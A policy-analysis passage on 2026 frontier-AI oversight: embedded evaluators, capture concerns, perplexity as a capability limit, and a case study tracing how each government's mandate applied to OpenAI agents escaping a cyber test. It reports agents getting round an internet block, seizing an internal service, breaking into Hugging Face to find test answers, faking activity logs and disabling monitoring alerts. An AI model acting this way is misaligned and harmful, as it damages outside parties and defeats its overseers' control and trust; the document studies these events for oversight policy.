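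Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff members employee-like access and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Under the terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The company's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

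OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope, so none necessarily sees the whole company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The access has already produced useful information. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. To judge how close recursive self-improvement is, a government would want this figure every quarter from every large developer, but no official is known to receive it.

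METR has access similar to a bank examiner's, but not the same authority. A bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank can't choose its examiners or send them away. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. If METR's staff saw a half-trained model breaking into computer networks, they could warn the company and publish a report, but they couldn't stop the training run. The published terms don't require them to tell the government. The external auditors under the Accord have the same limits.

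These arrangements weaken the practical objection that a law requiring outside access would interrupt development, since two leading developers have given outsiders access and kept working. A law could keep the same evaluators and change whom they answer to.

### Who gains from the rules

David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, for example by imposing costs that only the largest can afford. In *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), the Patriot Post also asks who stands to benefit most from the rules. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

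The FRONTIER Act's most expensive duties apply only to companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so the usual form of this objection does not fit it well. Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, says in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that it covers "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and spares startups. Amodei's plan is also limited to companies near the frontier.

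Capture could also happen in subtler ways. Capability thresholds could stop a challenger from overtaking the leader, and Anthropic is now one of the leaders. The speed limit should have the opposite effect, since it mainly slows whichever company is ahead. Auditors may also be lenient with the companies that pay them. The FRONTIER Act requires licensed auditors to show their independence from the industry and lets the Under Secretary revoke their licences. But very few organisations can do this work, so a regulator will hesitate to disqualify any of them.

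Karpf (2026) makes a related criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and doubting that the industry should be allowed to police itself. This is a reason for Congress to write the rules and for officials to enforce them. Sacks's worry is usually a reason for having fewer rules, but fewer rules would leave the same few companies to decide how fast to go.

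### Outdated rules and leaked secrets

The FRONTIER Act leaves the technical details to regulations that the Under Secretary must review every year, so Scott Kupor's argument that detailed laws go out of date applies less to this bill than to most AI laws. Auditors must explain how their methods will keep up with the technology and can lose their licences if those methods become obsolete.

The exception is the compute threshold, which the Under Secretary can raise above 10^26 operations to cover fewer models but can't lower to cover more. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations turned out to be as dangerous as one above the threshold, only Congress could bring it under the law.

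Companies also worry about protecting their secrets. An auditor with access to systems and staff could leak a training method, and reports collected in Washington would attract foreign spies. The bill lets companies restrict how auditors take notes or copy documents, and lets them require that some material be reviewed on the premises. It also exempts assessment reports from freedom of information requests and allows redactions in the public versions. Because a company could use security rules to obstruct an audit, the auditor must describe any serious limit on access in its report.

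Every additional person with access could make a mistake or take a bribe, but a few vetted auditors add little to the risk from the thousands of employees who already work at these companies. The FRONTIER Act doesn't require companies to hand unreleased models to a government tester, which would be riskier, as the British institute's incident in July showed.

### The search for a measure of capability

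Amodei's thresholds and speed limit need a way to determine when one model is significantly more capable than another. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each step. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. He uses the logarithm of perplexity, also called loss:

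log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values of both log-perplexity and perplexity are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed evolving limits of this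 kind on 30 November and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

Perplexity has a clear advantage over counting training operations because it measures what training achieved rather than what went into it. Better algorithms lower it even when the amount of computation stays the same. A company can also measure it on a checkpoint during the main run, long before there is a product to test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate to be one of several measures.

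OpenAI's figures also show how quickly a company could reach a limit. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the old rate but about seven weeks at the new one, which is less time than the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary to write a rule.

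Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run. Companies could easily game a loss limit. It would also push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which the limit does not count.

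The last two problems could easily occur together. A company close to a limit on code prediction could leave some code out of the main training run to keep the model's log-perplexity above the limit, then teach the model to program through reinforcement learning. The company would have kept its promise, but the finished model might be just as capable.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, and the sum in the formula is −120 for both. A model that splits the passage into 120 tokens has a log-perplexity of 1.0, while one that splits it into 180 has a log-perplexity of 0.67 and appears to have passed OpenAI's danger zone. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this particular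 problem.

A common limit would also need a common test. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own private code, which its competitors can't use. If every company had the test text, any of them could train on it or avoid it, so an outsider would have to keep the text secret and run the measurements. NIST would be a natural choice because measurement is its main job and it already tests unreleased models.

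The lack of a good measure of capability is a serious objection to writing capability thresholds into law now, but a much weaker one to incident reports, auditors or embedded evaluators, because none of these requires agreement on how capable a model is. Outsiders with access to several companies' unreleased models would also be well placed to find a better measure.

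## One laboratory incident tested against each mandate

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. The main model behind the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and only a few of its staff used. Most AI laws apply around the time a model is released, so the breach tests them severely.

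### Who knew what, and when

The dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report and OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened | Who is known to have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | In a training run, an agent tries to get round its internet block and fails | Nobody |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet | An OpenAI team, at about this time |
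| 27 June | A security alert leads to a test in which agents are exchanging messages | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal service until it fails | OpenAI's security staff, who find that someone has taken control of the service |
| 7–8 July | Cyber tests resume, and agents get back online | Nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
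| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | OpenAI, which tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the prototype | |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting of agents online and OpenAI's discovery that they had attacked another company. Hugging Face blamed an AI agent in its announcement but could not say whose model the agent used (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

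It is less clear when officials found out. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the FBI received an alert before OpenAI noticed anything. The alert probably came from Hugging Face, since nobody else is known to have detected the attack by then. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the report does not give a date for that contact.

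OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor did not run on these tests. An official with a right to inspect OpenAI in June could have learned this by asking which tests the monitor covered.

### The US federal bodies

No federal AI law required OpenAI to report the escape to a monitoring body. CAISI could have asked to see the prototype under its voluntary agreement with OpenAI, and OpenAI could have declined. Neither CAISI nor the National Security Agency could have ordered OpenAI to stop the test.

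In June, the administration had delayed the launch of the model family that included GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack. News that OpenAI could release those models broadly came on 8 July, the day the agents got back online. The prototype, which did most of the damage, had no launch date, so nothing prompted a review of it.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that a similar attack by a foreign state would probably violate a criminal law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law mainly covers intentional access, and OpenAI says nobody directed its agents to attack Hugging Face. The FBI could still investigate, but investigating one crime wouldn't keep officials informed about what a company is testing.

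The White House's voluntary arrangements came later. Officials presented the testing framework in August, the companies signed the Accord in September, and the Super Intelligence Force began work in October. CAISI's guidance on incidents during training also dates from October. Its advice to notify the government fits this case well, but OpenAI could have ignored it.

The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation, and members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI "to little avail", Mission Local reports. But OpenAI did notify outside organisations that its models had affected. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that it had sent incident notices to 100 of them by 30 September. The notices covered the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents.

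### California

California's SB 53 was the only American frontier-AI law in force that could have required a report. The state's emergency office decided the breach fell below the threshold. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

The office seems right about the three categories that require harm, since nobody is known to have died or been injured and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. Its position on the deception category is more doubtful. An independent report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. The law excludes evaluations designed to bring out deception, and KQED says this exclusion applies to the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But OpenAI's test measured hacking, and the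 first escapes in May happened during training. The state could still argue that the deception did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and no court seems to have considered the question.

If the duty applied, the 15 days would have run from 20 July to 4 August, when the incident was already public. If they ran instead from the internal team's observations around 26 May, the report would have been due on about 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. A duty to report early signs would therefore have been much more useful than a duty to report the breach. Even after receiving a report, the emergency office could not have inspected the model or stopped the tests.

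OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). He sued under the state's existing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to all businesses.

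The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, while assuring the public that they were strictly controlled. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If this is true, even the legal power to demand documents produced very little in the first seven weeks.

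The financial penalty could be small. The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so it would have to prove 200 violations by both to collect $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total will depend on how the court counts violations. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices and a judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order could govern how OpenAI trains and tests models before release, which would give California far more control over development than SB 53 does.

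OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Both points may be true, but neither rebuts the claim that OpenAI's earlier assurances were misleading.

Other states acted without a frontier-AI law. On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a joint demand from 15 states. The states told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama, one of the 15, later opened its own investigation.

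Much of the public evidence still comes from investigators OpenAI chose to admit. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. They also agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. Their report provides good evidence of what the agents did but much less evidence of what managers knew.

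OpenAI has since dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. According to Duball, one of them told reporters they had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. SB 53 might not have protected them even if they had been reporting a danger, because it doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators.

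### New York and the UK

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force, so it did not require OpenAI to report the breach. If it had been, its 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, counting from OpenAI's discovery on the 20th. But New York defines an incident the same way California does, so the shorter deadline would probably not have applied to this breach. The state office has no power to inspect a model or stop a test.

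OpenAI had no legal duty to tell the UK's AI Security Institute about the breach, and the institute had no power to inspect the prototype or halt its use. The institute had, however, found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, complex cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) cited this finding in its first announcement and said the incident confirmed it in a real setting.

The institute had therefore measured the dangerous ability of one of the two models, but it is not known to have tested the other, the prototype. Its tests used simulated networks, so they could not have revealed that OpenAI's real test environment was leaking. Later that month, containment failed in the institute's own cyber tests, so official testers did not have safer practices by default.

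### The European Union

On paper, the EU had the clearest reporting requirement. The AI Act already required companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and the code of practice that OpenAI had signed allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Counted from 20 July, the deadline was 25 July.

Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the duty covered this case. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) says the Act may not have required the report OpenAI filed. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable, though future incidents may not be. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol supports Herbosch's view, because OpenAI was bringing that model to market the same month. For the prototype alone, OpenAI could rely on the exclusion for research and testing.

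The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August, so in July it could not compel OpenAI to answer, demand access to the model or fine the company for a late report. It has since sent OpenAI formal questions and may open an investigation. Its power to recall a model would not have helped, because the prototype was never on the market.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident but filed no formal report on the earlier RubyGems incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before the duty to report applies. The Commission could reduce the doubt by issuing guidance on whether an escape from a test counts and when the duty begins.

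### China and South Korea

China's rules on generative AI did not entitle the Cyberspace Administration to a report, because the prototype provided no service to the Chinese public. The rules probably would not have covered a similar prototype at a Chinese laboratory either. Chinese officials could have used other laws or informal pressure, but the filing system would not have alerted them to a model that no customer could use. They are not known to have taken any action over this breach.

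South Korea had a stronger case than it might seem because its AI Basic Act had been in force since January and OpenAI already provided AI services there. If the prototype met the Act's conditions, OpenAI had to monitor and respond to safety accidents and report the results to the science ministry, which can inspect a company and order it to suspend an activity.

Each step in that argument is open to challenge. OpenAI says the prototype was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol but has not said how much computation its training used, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed the Korean threshold. The ministry would also have to show that tests on OpenAI's research systems affected the Korean market, though it could point to Korean developers' use of Hugging Face. The ministry had promised to investigate only serious cases during the Act's first year, and it is not known to have investigated this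 one.

### The same model with no outside victim

Suppose the prototype had behaved the same way but stayed inside OpenAI's network, and OpenAI had shut it down without releasing it. This is close to what happened in late June and early July, when agents took control of an internal service and caused an outage. OpenAI reported the software flaw to the vendor on 6 July and resumed its tests the next day. There is no public sign that it told any government.

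Without Hugging Face, nobody outside OpenAI would have detected an intrusion or alerted the FBI, and the 15 states would have had no breach to write about. Bonta's nuisance claim would be much weaker because it depends on danger to the public. He could still sue over misleading safety statements, but only after learning that they were misleading.

The EU's duty to report a serious incident would become much harder to apply. A break-in to OpenAI's own systems might still count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code of practice. But a model that OpenAI never sold would be largely outside the Act, unless it came from the same large training run as one on the European market. South Korea could no longer base its argument on the effect on Korean users. OpenAI had no duty to report to the American testers or the British institute in the first place, and they would also have little occasion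 to ask for access to a model with no launch date.

Two Californian duties would still apply. A large developer must send the summaries of internal-use risk that Cal OES describes, whether or not an incident occurs. It must also report some cases of deception that harm nobody. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That sounds closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face attack does, because it happened during internal use rather than an evaluation. Reports to the state are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI sent one. Developers will have similar duties in New York from January.

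This variant is not rare. Xinhua reports that OpenAI told California investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing, only 27 of which it had publicly disclosed. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and some may have affected outsiders. The Attorney General learned the total only after a public attack gave him a reason to ask.

### The strongest power at each stage

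The table shows what each body's own mandate allows in December 2026. "Ask" means a company can refuse, and "inspect" means the body has a legal right to examine a model or company. "Disputed" marks a power that exists only on a broad reading of the law. The table excludes general powers such as export controls, subpoenas and lawsuits.

| Body | Planning and training | Testing and internal use | Release | Use after release |
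|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Super Intelligence Force | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| CAISI and the NSA | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| California's emergency office and Attorney General | Require reports | Require reports | Require reports | Require reports |
| New York's DIGIT office | None; require reports from January 2027 | None; require reports from January 2027 | None; require reports from January 2027 | None; require reports from January 2027 |
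| UK AI Security Institute | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| EU AI Office | Require reports; inspect (disputed) | Inspect (disputed) | Stop | Stop |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | None | None | Stop | Stop |
| South Korea's science ministry | Stop (disputed) | Stop (disputed) | Stop | Stop |

Before a model is released, the strongest undisputed power any body has is to require reports. The undisputed powers to stop a model all appear in the last two columns, and no American or British body holds one. CAISI and the British institute, which have the longest public records of testing unreleased American models, can only make requests, whatever the stage.

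China's row changes the most, because its officials have no power over a model kept inside a company but can block its release to the public. California's row doesn't change, so its officials have the same modest power over a prototype as over a product with millions of users.
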